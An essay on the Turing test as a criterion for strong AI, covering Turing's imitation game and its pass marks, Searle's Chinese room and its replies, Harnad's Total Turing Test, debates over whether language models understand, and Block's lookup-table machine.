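# The Turing Test as a Criterion for Strong AI, and the Child-Level Alternative

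## What Turing proposed, and what "strong AI" means

The Turing test is a test of machine intelligence in which a judge questions unseen contestants by text and tries to tell the machine from the human. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1950 as the imitation game. Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about what passing it would show. Some take it as the mark of "strong AI", a phrase with two different meanings, one about minds and one about abilities. An easier alternative requires the machine only to pass for a child of a stated age. Turing also suggested writing a "child machine", a program with a child's abilities, and then teaching it, but he meant this as a way to build a machine that could play the adult game, not as an easier test.

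### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing starts with the question "Can machines think?" but almost immediately replaces it with a party game. He argues that answering the original question from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would mean running something like a Gallup poll, which he considers absurd.

Three people play: a man (A), a woman (B) and a judge, whom Turing calls the interrogator. The judge sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must say at the end which is the man. They communicate by teleprinter so that the judge can't hear their voices. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly. If the judge asks about the length of his hair, he might describe a shingled cut with strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the judge, probably best by telling the truth, but insisting that she is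 the woman doesn't settle the question because the man can say the same.

Turing then has a machine take the man's part and asks whether the judge will "decide wrongly as often" as when a man and a woman play. He substitutes this question, which compares two error rates, for "Can machines think?"

Read literally, Turing's wording has the machine impersonate a woman, and some commentators read it that way. Bernardo Gonçalves, in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), counts four pairings of players A and B in Turing's text. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to the 2004 reprint, argues against the literal reading. Later in the paper Turing gives B's part to a man, and in 1952 he said that the machine has to pretend to be a man. On the usual reading, the machine plays against a human contestant of either sex and tries to pass as human. This is the three-party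 test, in which one judge, one machine and one human take part at the same time.

The judge may raise any subject. In Turing's sample answers, the contestant declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, finds a checkmate in a small chess problem, and takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764, giving 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error, which could be a misprint, but he later explains that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would expose it. He restricted the exchange to text because he wanted a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities, and saw no point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh.

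Two years later, Turing changed the format in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. A jury replaces the lone judge. The test has two parties because the jury faces one contestant at a time and decides whether that contestant is a human or a machine. Each jury has to judge "quite a number of times", and sometimes the contestant is a man, so a jury cannot safely answer "machine" every time. The machine passes if it deceives a "considerable proportion" of the jury.

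Turing also said that the jurors should not be experts on machines, which makes the machine's task easier. In *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), Gonçalves traces this choice to Turing's dispute with critics who were sure that humans stood above everything else in nature. A blind test in front of an ordinary person was a lighthearted way to challenge that confidence. The 1952 rules are otherwise strict. As the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the jury may ask anything, and its questions, like those in a law court, don't have to be real questions. The machine may use "all sorts of tricks" to seem human.

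### A prediction and three pass marks

The most quoted number in the 1950 paper comes from a forecast. Turing believed that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questioning. He presents this as a belief and, a few lines later, defends the usefulness of conjectures. He never says that a machine that reaches this level has passed the test.

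Many people have nonetheless read the forecast as the rule for passing the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes the two, treating the success rate, the length of the conversation and the number of exchanges as adjustable in the test and fixed only in the forecast. Turing's other forecast also supports this distinction. IEEE Spectrum reports that he said on the radio it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. If he had considered 70% after five minutes a pass, he must have pushed the date back by half a century in two years. He may have changed his mind, but it seems more natural to suppose that he had two levels of performance in mind, and that the one he expected by 2000 fell well short of the full test.

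Researchers have used three different pass marks for the Turing test, and a machine can pass by one and fail by another. All three can be expressed as how often the judge identifies the contestants correctly in a three-party test. A judge who guesses at random would be right 50% of the time.

- Under the 70% figure, the machine passes if the judge is right no more than 70% of the time. It need only fool the judge in three games out of ten.
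- Under the chance mark, the judge must do no better than the coin. Experimenters often report this as the machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human, and the mark is then 50%.
- Under the man-woman mark, the experimenters also run Turing's original party game with a man and a woman. The machine passes if the judge is wrong about it at least as often as judges are wrong about the man.

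A machine that judges identify correctly in 60% of games passes by the 70% standard but fails if judges must do no better than chance. The man-woman standard requires running that game first. The machine passes if judges spot the man in 80% of those games and fails if they spot him in 45%.

The man-woman mark has the best claim to be Turing's own. It is the comparison he wrote down, and Copeland treats the party game as part of the scoring procedure, although Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges dismissed it as a red herring. The comparison is sensible because some judges are bad at seeing through any pretence, and the party game measures how bad they are. But it doubles the work, and the result depends on how well men can pass for women over a keyboard, which varies with time and place.

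Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, ran both games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They think treating 70% as a pass mark misreads Turing. In their man-woman game, the judges were right in 16 of 37 trials (43%), which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. For these judges, the man-woman mark was therefore close to the chance mark, and the researchers say this analysis alone gives no grounds for recommending one mark over another. They still prefer the man-woman game because it is closer to Turing's idea. With only 37 trials, the plausible range for the true figure runs from 28% to 59%, so a machine could do well against one end of the range and badly against the other.

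If a machine imitated people perfectly, judges could only guess, and its win rate would settle at the chance mark of 50%. A win rate well above 50% means that judges notice a difference between the two contestants but draw the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps because the machine fits their picture of a person better than the actual person does. Such a machine passes by the 70% figure and the chance mark, and also by the man-woman mark unless the men fool their judges even more often. Passing does not show that the machine is indistinguishable from a human.

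### The reply from other minds

A critic can accept all of this and still doubt that conversation is evidence of thinking. In a 1949 lecture, Jefferson argued that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing calls this objection the argument from consciousness.

Turing replies that if being a machine is the only way to be sure it thinks, the same standard must apply to people. Anyone who held to it could not be sure that anyone else thinks. This is solipsism, and Turing did not suppose that Jefferson wanted it. In practice, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" and judge by behaviour, and Turing asks that the machine get the same treatment.

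Turing compares the test to an oral examination, which is used to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagines examining a machine that has written a sonnet beginning with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it would not scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner brings up Mr Pickwick and points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine objects that people mean a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call a machine's answers "an easy contrivance" if it could keep answering like this.

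An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates three ideas combined in Jefferson's objection: that certainty about a mind requires being that mind, that thinking requires self-awareness, and that an intellect cannot exist apart from desires and feelings. Turing's reply is effective against the demand for certainty but addresses the other two ideas less directly. The oral examination shows what evidence of understanding or feeling might look like in a machine, but someone who thinks the machine merely produces the right words will say the same about its answers in the examination.

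There is also room to doubt that people judge one another by behaviour. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, argues that we credit anyone visibly human with the ability to think, and that coherent conversation comes second. If a man talked in echoes and evasions, we would suspect bad faith or brain damage before we concluded that he could not think. This seems right as a description. It does not refute Turing's reply, because he thought we should set aside evidence such as looking human, but it does weaken the parity he asks for between people and machines. We interpret other people's behaviour knowing that they have brains like ours and grew up much as we did. We lack that background with a machine, so we have only its conversation to judge by.

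Turing granted that there is a mystery about consciousness, but he did not think it had to be solved before answering the question in his paper. Whether he was justified in setting it aside depends on what the test is supposed to establish.

### Two meanings of "strong AI"

The philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase "strong AI" in 1980 for a thesis he wanted to refute, that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands. Outside philosophy, people more often use the phrase to mean human-level AI, a machine with the general intellectual abilities of a person, whether or not it has an inner life. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is close to this second meaning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns that without a test nobody can assess progress toward human-level AI in this second sense. Temtsin and colleagues also have this sense in mind when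 they suggest that a properly run Turing test could help decide whether a system counts as AGI, a term that has had financial stakes since Microsoft and OpenAI wrote it into a contract.

Suppose a machine played hundreds of games, each several hours long, against judges who tested it with proofs, jokes, moral dilemmas and disputes about last week's news, and the judges never did better than chance. There would be little left to argue about on human-level AI, at least for abilities that a person can show in writing, because a sceptic would have to deny that the machine could do things the judges had just watched it do. But the results would not help settle whether the machine was strong AI in Searle's sense. Searle grants the performance from the start, since the man in his Chinese room thought experiment gives perfect written answers in Chinese without knowing the language. More games would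 therefore not change his mind, and it is hard to see why they should.

Conversely, a machine could have a modest kind of mind but lack most human abilities, as many animals presumably do. It would fail the test, but Searle's thesis might still be true of it.

The test is an awkward way to measure even human-level AI, because it judges how closely a machine resembles a human rather than how capable it is. A machine that could multiply ten-digit numbers instantly would have to hide that ability to pass. A machine that never lied would fail as soon as the judge asked whether it was a machine, since the human contestant is there to help the judge and would answer truthfully. Failing may therefore be weak evidence about what a machine can do. Passing is stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on what the judges asked. Five minutes of small talk tests very few human abilities, and the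 game excludes by design everything that needs eyes or hands.

### Criterion or evidence

Turing called success in the game his "criterion for 'thinking'". Here, a criterion is a condition that settles the question if it is met, whereas evidence only makes an answer more likely. Scholars have variously read his proposal as offering a criterion, evidence, or something more than either.

The most ambitious reading treats the game as an operational definition of thinking, which would make passing both necessary and sufficient for thinking. Hodges and the cognitive scientist Robert French have read Turing this way, and Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, calls this the orthodox interpretation. But Turing said on the radio, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking," and added that he saw no need to agree on one.

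The 1950 paper also rules out the claim that a machine must pass the test to count as thinking. Turing writes that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. He then raises the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a man does. He calls this objection "a very strong one" and replies only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play the game well. This reply concedes that a machine may think and still fail the test.

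Copeland concludes that success in the test is arguably a sufficient but not a necessary condition for thinking. He compares it to breathing, since anyone who breathes spontaneously is alive, but a person can be alive without doing so. On Copeland's reading, Turing claimed only that success is sufficient in the actual world, not in every imaginable world. An objection that relies on a fantastic machine could therefore refute a definition of thinking, but not a rule about machines that people can really build.

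According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti hold nearly the reverse of Turing's view. They think that failing the test rules out intelligence in a machine, but passing does not establish it. That may be a defensible view of conversation and intelligence.

James Moor, a philosopher who wrote about the test from the 1970s on, thought that a pass gives inductive evidence of intelligence. Passing a rigorous test would justify inferring that a machine was intelligent, but later discoveries could overturn the inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his example, in which we learn that a hidden human had been running the machine by remote control. The encyclopedia itself treats the strength of the evidence as a matter of degree. Success in many long games with varied, skilled judges and human contestants should raise our confidence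 far more than success in one short game with novices.

Copeland and Moor disagree less than they seem to. Any finite set of trials leaves some doubt about whether a machine can really play the game well, and both can agree that the answer is a matter of probability. They differ over whether a machine that really can play well might still not think. On Copeland's reading, Turing holds that in the actual world any such machine does think, while Moor leaves open the possibility that it doesn't.

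Proudfoot thinks both the orthodox reading and Moor's get Turing's aim wrong. She starts from his 1948 report, which contains an early form of the game. A poor chess player plays either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person following a program with pencil and paper, and may find it quite hard to tell which. Turing says in the report that how intelligent a thing's behaviour seems to us depends on our own mood and education no less than on the thing itself, and he calls intelligence an "emotional concept". Proudfoot concludes that, for Turing, the judge's response is part of what makes a machine intelligent. On this reading, no fact about intelligence exists apart from observers, so a pass would not be a sign of some hidden inner process.

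Her reading explains, as the others do not, why Turing built the test around whether a person is taken in. But it needs more support than the 1948 passage clearly gives. Turing says there that the extent to which we *regard* something as intelligent depends as much on our state of mind as on the properties of the object. That could be true even if intelligence itself were a plain fact about the machine. On balance, the 1950 and 1952 texts best fit Copeland's reading, that Turing was offering a sufficient condition for real machines and real judges, not a definition. Even if Turing meant this, the claim that a pass is sufficient needs its own defence, and a stronger one for strong AI in Searle's sense than for human-level AI.

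## Searle's Chinese room: passing without understanding

The best-known argument that a machine could pass the Turing test without understanding anything comes from the Berkeley philosopher John Searle (1932–2025). In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) challenged the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, Schank's program could answer "no" without being told, because it had a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story, and that it explained how people understand stories. Searle denied both claims.

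### The man in the room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which to him is just squiggles. He then receives a second batch, along with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first by shape alone. A third batch comes with more English rules, telling him which shapes to hand back in response to the shapes in that batch. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.

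The same people also give him stories in English and question him about them, and he answers as any native speaker would. After a while he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that a judge who saw only his answers would take him for a native speaker of Chinese as well. He understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones. Searle claims that a computer running the program is like the person in the room answering in Chinese, since both have the symbols and the rules.

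The man in the room is a "paper machine" like the one in Turing's 1948 report, but a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich is a closer forerunner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the story, in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Searle gives the whole job to one person, who can report whether he understood anything.

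### The argument and its target

Searle later set out the reasoning in numbered steps. In Searle's *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), it goes roughly as follows:

1. Computer programs are syntactic. Their rules apply to symbols by shape, whatever the symbols stand for.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics. Thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
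4. Therefore, programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

Searle uses the Chinese room to support the premise that syntax does not suffice for semantics. He extends the example by supposing that the man gets bored and decides to read the symbols as chess moves, while someone looking in through the window reads them as stock-market predictions. The symbol shuffling alone does not make either reading wrong or the Chinese reading right.

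Many critics object that a running computer is more than syntax. It is a physical system whose states cause one another, while a program that isn't running does nothing. The philosopher David Chalmers makes the point with a parody of Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle grants that computers have physical powers, such as humming and giving off heat, but he says that believers in strong AI can't appeal to them, because on their view only the program matters and the hardware could be old beer cans.

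This is a good answer to anyone who thinks silicon is special. It doesn't quite answer Chalmers, who argues that the program determines how a machine's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. That organisation may or may not be enough for meaning. Searle calls it a logical truth that symbols alone are not mental contents, but a machine running a program also has physical parts that affect one another in an organised way.

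Searle's conclusion is also narrower than it often sounds, because he denies only that running the right program would be enough by itself for thinking. He believes machines can think, since brains are machines, and he regards it as an open question whether something made of silicon could think too. He sets no limit on what programs can do, so the thought experiment gives no grounds for predicting that machines will fail at conversation, medicine or mathematics. Searle often compares a computer model of thinking with a computer model of digestion, which won't digest a pizza. The comparison has little force for human-level AI, because a correct translation is still correct if the program that produced it understands nothing.

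If Searle's argument is sound, passing the test can't be a criterion for strong AI in his sense. Searle uses the imaginary man to argue that actual computers do nothing the man isn't doing. If he is right, a real machine that passed would lack understanding too, even though no actual person could work through such a program by hand in a lifetime. Copeland's reading of Turing, which concerns only the actual world, would then not avoid the problem. A defender of the test has to show that there is understanding somewhere in the room, or say what the room leaves out.

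### Is the understanding in the whole system?

The most common reply is that Searle should look for understanding in the whole system, which includes the man, the rule book, the stores of symbols and the scratch paper. The system might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, just as a brain understands English even though none of its neurons do.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The entire system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" meant.

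This assumes that a person must understand whatever any part of that person understands, which is doubtful. Copeland points out that modules in our brains solve the equations we need to catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve them if asked. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block think memorising the program would create something like two people in one head, one knowing only English and the other only Chinese. Cole notes that if the people outside ask in Chinese how tall the speaker is, or what he had for breakfast, the answers won't describe Searle. The same program might also answer questions in Korean, with different memories and opinions, while its Chinese answers include a denial of knowing any Korean. Cole argues that any minds that understood would then be distinct from both Searle and the whole system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the virtual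 mind reply.

Searle has a better rejoinder than the memory trick. He says the only reason to posit a second mind is that the Chinese answers are good enough to pass the Turing test, and whether that is a good reason is what is in dispute. He adds that, by the same logic, we'd have to credit stomachs with understanding, since at some level of description a stomach processes information. The comparison seems weak, because a stomach can't answer questions. But he is right that the reply gives no independent reason to think anyone in the room understands Chinese. Cole and Copeland show that the man's ignorance doesn't rule out understanding elsewhere, so I don't think the thought experiment is the "decisive" refutation Searle took it for.

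 That still leaves a sceptic about the test with no reason to become a believer.

### Robots and simulated brains

Other critics agree that nothing in the sealed room understands, but propose putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. It could then see hamburgers and pick them up, and its symbols might come to mean something. Searle replies that the camera would only send the man more symbols. The man wouldn't know that these came from a camera, or that some of the symbols he hands back move the robot's legs. Searle also points out that this reply abandons strong AI as he defined it, because it adds causal relations with the world to the program.

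The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought Searle had made a simple mistake here. A little man passing notes inside a robot's head may be the wrong sort of connection between symbols and things, but it doesn't follow that every connection would be wrong. Fodor seems right about the logic, although he admitted that nobody knew what the right connection was. Both sides accept the point that matters for the Turing test, which is that if words get their meaning partly from a speaker's dealings with things, a judge at a keyboard needs to know whether the machine has had such dealings but can't observe them directly.

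A third proposal is to simulate the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by imagining the man with a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and a rule book for turning the valves. Chinese answers come out of the pipes, but neither the man nor the plumbing understands them. In Searle's view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out the brain's causal power to produce understanding.

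The thought experiment was strongest when the man in the room could tell us that he didn't understand. Now he is turning taps in a system much larger than himself, and the case rests on a feeling that pipes can't understand. Neurons might not seem any more capable of understanding to somebody walking among them. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn points out an odd consequence of Searle's view. Suppose surgeons replaced your brain cells one at a time with chips that did the same job. You would go on talking exactly as before, but if Searle is right, at some point you would stop meaning anything by it. Searle can accept this without contradiction, but it is hard to say when it would happen or how you would find out.

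Paul and Patricia Churchland, writing alongside Searle in Scientific American (1990), also attacked the reliance on intuition. They imagine someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but they oscillate far too slowly to be visible. Likewise, our failure to see understanding in a man shuffling paper may not show that it is absent. The Churchlands agreed that the room doesn't understand, but they thought that a network built more like a brain might. Searle answered with a "Chinese gym", in which many English speakers each do the work of one node in the network and none of them learns any Chinese. Since one man working step by step can carry out any computation that the group can, Searle saw no reason to treat networks differently.

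Searle concedes that if a robot behaved just like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be rational and even "irresistible" to credit it with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He says we would stop doing so if we learned that a formal program accounted for the behaviour. Moor views a pass similarly, but for him discovering a hidden human operator, rather than a program, would overturn the inference. Everyone involved in a Turing test knows beforehand that the machine runs a program, so on Searle's view the result should never persuade them.

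### Other people

One objection Searle heard was Turing's reply to Jefferson, that we have only behaviour to go on with other people too. Searle answers briefly that the issue is what he is attributing to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He argues that it can't be just computation and the right output, because those can exist without understanding.

That is a fair distinction, but anyone who runs a Turing test wants an answer to the question Searle sets aside. His own answer is that we credit apes and dogs with minds because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because we can see that they are made of stuff like ours, with eyes, noses and skin. He allows that Martians might understand things even if their brains had a different chemistry, and he calls this an empirical question, but he doesn't say what experiment would answer it. Without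 shared biology, their behaviour would be most of our evidence, and it is difficult to see why it should count for a Martian and not for a machine unless we already knew that programs can't produce understanding.

### Harnad's dictionary and the Total Turing Test

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepts Searle's argument against the text-only test but thinks a harder test escapes it. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asks how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, and not just for the people who read its output. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find that every definition leads to more symbols they can't read. They might eventually decipher it, as cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts, by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks a purely symbolic program is in the position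 of someone trying to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the dictionary, which he considers impossible.

Harnad's solution is to tie some words to the senses. A system could learn from experience which features of a visual image reliably distinguish horses from other things, and attach the name "horse" to whatever has them. After doing the same for stripes, it could learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes", and recognise the first zebra it met. Only a basic vocabulary needs direct grounding, because words defined from it are grounded indirectly. Harnad suggested that neural networks might learn the features.

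Harnad (1991) builds the Total Turing Test on this idea in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*. The candidate is a robot that must converse and do everything else people can do in the world of objects and other people, so well that people can't tell its behavior from a person's. Its appearance doesn't count. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Harnad later placed the test on a scale that runs from toy fragments of human ability, through Turing's "pen-pal" version and then the robot, to a system that also matches us internally.

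Harnad uses sight to argue that the robot version escapes Searle's objection. To repeat the thought experiment, Searle must do everything the robot does internally and still fail to see. If he receives only the output of the robot's sensors, he isn't doing everything the robot does, and the systems reply is correct. If he does the sensors' job himself by looking at the objects, he sees them.

The argument is neat, but it shows only that Searle can't prove the robot fails to see, because he can't play the whole robot and stay blind. It doesn't follow that the robot does see, since bank doors have light sensors too, as Harnad himself mentions. Harnad admits that no Turing test can guarantee a mind, and he even says that he has no evidence at all that anyone else has one. This conflicts with his proposal of the Total Turing Test, because if behaviour is no evidence of a mind, a test that demands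 more behaviour isn't better evidence than one that demands less. His stronger point is that the test holds robots to the standard we already use with one another, and that the more a machine has to do, the fewer wrong designs will manage it.

*Peeking behind the screen* raises the opposite worry, that the robot version is unnecessary. It argues that if judges ran the ordinary test rigorously enough, only something with a human body and a human life could pass, which makes the test too hard to be a useful measure of intelligence. In 1991, Harnad similarly found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about the world "till doomsday" on hearsay alone. Large language models have since got much further on hearsay than that remark suggests. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) says that nobody can honestly deny being surprised by ChatGPT. He still thinks it lacks the sensory connections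 that would give its words meaning, and he guesses that regularities in language that appear only at enormous scale help to make up for that lack.

### Do language models understand?

Schank's group wrote its restaurant rules by hand, whereas a language model learns its own from huge amounts of text. Searle's argument applies to both, since the man in the room, or the crowd in the gym, could in principle do a language model's arithmetic. Others think the difference matters a great deal. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether such models understand what they read and write, and traces the sceptical side from Searle through Harnad to the "octopus test" of the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller.

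In Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually takes the place of one of the islanders. It can handle small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to. Bender and Koller conclude that no system can learn meaning from linguistic form alone, however large it grows.

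Unlike Searle, they expect a system that lacks meaning to perform worse. Current language models answer questions about bears and sticks easily, though they were trained on far more text than two islanders' messages. The example has therefore held up less well than the Chinese room, which never depended on a wrong answer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also warns against conflating separate criticisms. One can doubt that text alone can teach meaning, that a model's words connect to things in the world, or that a model intends to communicate anything, and evidence against one of these doubts may not answer the others.

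Recent sceptics focus mainly on whether language models' words connect to the world. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because they work on text written by people who perceive things, handle them and take responsibility for what they say about them. Any grounding in the models' output is therefore borrowed from those people. Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, uses a different thought experiment to reach a similar conclusion, arguing that an "ambiguity barrier" stops models from tying words to definite concepts.

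According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), Harnad thinks that training on images merely replaces the Chinese–Chinese dictionary with a "Chinese-image dictionary", because the images reach the model as more statistics. This is a little puzzling, since he proposed in 1990 that a neural network could ground names by learning which features of sensory images go with them. A model trained on labelled photographs appears to do something quite similar. The remaining difference seems to be that Harnad's robot would gather its own images and act on what it saw.

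The best evidence on the other side comes from looking inside the models. In an experiment known as Othello-GPT, researchers trained a network to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They found that its internal activity encoded the state of the board. When they altered that encoding, the network's predictions changed to suit the altered position, so the network was using the encoding to make its predictions. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) lists this result together with work that found geographical coordinates inside language models. It also cites findings that models lose track of changing situations, struggle with several steps of causal reasoning, and are fragile when researchers alter the structure of a task.

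These findings undermine the idea that a system trained to predict text can pick up only surface patterns among words. Sometimes the best way to predict a text is to model what it describes. But the findings don't affect Searle's argument. Suppose the rule book tells the man to keep an eight-by-eight grid of marks and update it whenever new symbols arrive. He would be tracking a game of Othello without knowing it was a game.

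The grid has meaning only if there is a reason to say that it is *about* Othello. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) tentatively suggests that patterns of words occurring together could ground a model's output, provided that those patterns have the right causes. Presumably those causes involve the writers' experience. People write "smoke" near "fire" largely because they have seen the two together, so their text carries some information about the world even for a reader that cannot see. A sceptic can object that this information is second-hand. Most people's knowledge of Antarctica is also second-hand, although, unlike such a reader, they have seen ice.

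The disagreement is partly about what understanding is. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that Searle requires awareness of understanding, while the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Anders Søgaard do not. An encoded Othello board could therefore be a small part of understanding on Dennett's view, but on Searle's it is irrelevant unless it is evidence about consciousness.

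Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, try to make the word "understanding" usable before this dispute is settled. They imagine a doctor who gets an intriguing diagnosis from a model and has to decide whether the model grasps how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments fit together or is only parroting medical language. She can't tell from a score of 95% on a benchmark, because the model may have achieved it with shortcuts that fail on an unusual patient. Drawing on studies of models' internal workings, they argue that many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer. They would credit a model with understanding to the extent that sound mechanisms reliably come into play and control its answers.

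If they are right about the mechanisms, Turing's comparison with an oral examination is weakened. When a student explains a topic well, the examiner can presume that the student can also make predictions about it and spot mistakes, because in people these abilities usually go together. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this inference is risky with language models, where a good explanation and a good prediction may depend on different mechanisms. A few impressive answers therefore tell a judge less about a machine than the same answers would about a person. This is a problem even for someone who cares only about human-level AI and not about whether the machine has a mind.

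## Block's lookup table, and how long a test must be

Searle held that no program could be enough for understanding. Ned Block thought some programs might be, and used one very unintelligent program to make a narrower point. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that stores a sensible reply to anything a judge could type in an hour, and so passes an hour-long Turing test by looking up what to say next. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the idea in 1956.

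### A machine with the intelligence of a toaster

A person can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines a large, clever and well-funded team of programmers listing all the conversations in which the second speaker always makes sense. The team will probably have to give that speaker a single personality, and Block uses his Aunt Bertha's as an example.

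The machine holds the finished list on tape. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge replies with C. The machine then finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up.

Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that conversation. Yet the machine can answer whatever the judge says, using replies its programmers finished writing before the judge sat down. A two-way radio can't do this, because it only relays replies from somebody who has heard the question. Block is attacking the view that intelligence *is* the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. His machine has that capacity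 but no intelligence, so the view is false. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

Block also has a simpler example, which a colleague told him was a true story. Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, moving first against one and second against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board. Once you know this, you can't judge his talent from the games.

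Psychologism doesn't require a thinker to work like a human. Block allows that Martians with quite different mental machinery could be as intelligent as we are, and so could a computer with general methods for learning and solving problems, even if programmers had put those methods there. He requires only a certain "richness" of processing, and admits he can't say much about what it is. He thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had written the tape, so its dependence on other people's intelligence isn't what makes it unintelligent.

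The computer scientist Drew McDermott is one of the few people to dispute the verdict that Block's table is no more intelligent than a toaster. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, supposes that cognitive science one day produces a program that models a human mind. An automatic procedure could then rewrite that program as a table, with no team of writers imagining conversations. If the original had mental states, McDermott sees no reason to deny them to the rewritten version, so he thinks nobody can dismiss the table's intelligence without further argument. This is hard to accept, because a printed multiplication table doesn't multiply, even if a calculator worked out the entries. If any thinking went into Block's table, it seems more natural to say that it happened while the table was being filled in.

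*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows this. Even if that is right, it would be little help to a judge with only an hour, because every reply on the tape is one a sensible person might give.

### How big the table would be

Shannon estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of texts someone might write. Four hundred characters of questions from the judge, about 80 words, therefore allow 2^400 different texts, or about 10^120. A common upper estimate of the information the universe can hold is also about 10^120 bits. A table that stored a single bit of reply for each of those texts would use all of that capacity.

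This is only an illustration, since one bit per character is an average for normal prose and a judge may type something odd. Other ways of counting give much larger numbers. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gets 10^400 entries for a 100-word conversation with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, because it includes every jumble of words. One bit per character would give about 10^150. Block assumed that 10^15 sentences of 20 words make sense and that a hundred of them fit in an hour, which gives 10^1500 conversations. McDermott allows the judge 500 characters a turn and finds more than 10^367 possible inputs for a single turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his published total for a conversation of 50 exchanges as about 10^22278.

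None of this worried Block, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. He added that the machine might be physically possible if matter were infinitely divisible somewhere, perhaps with creatures the size of electrons to do the recording.

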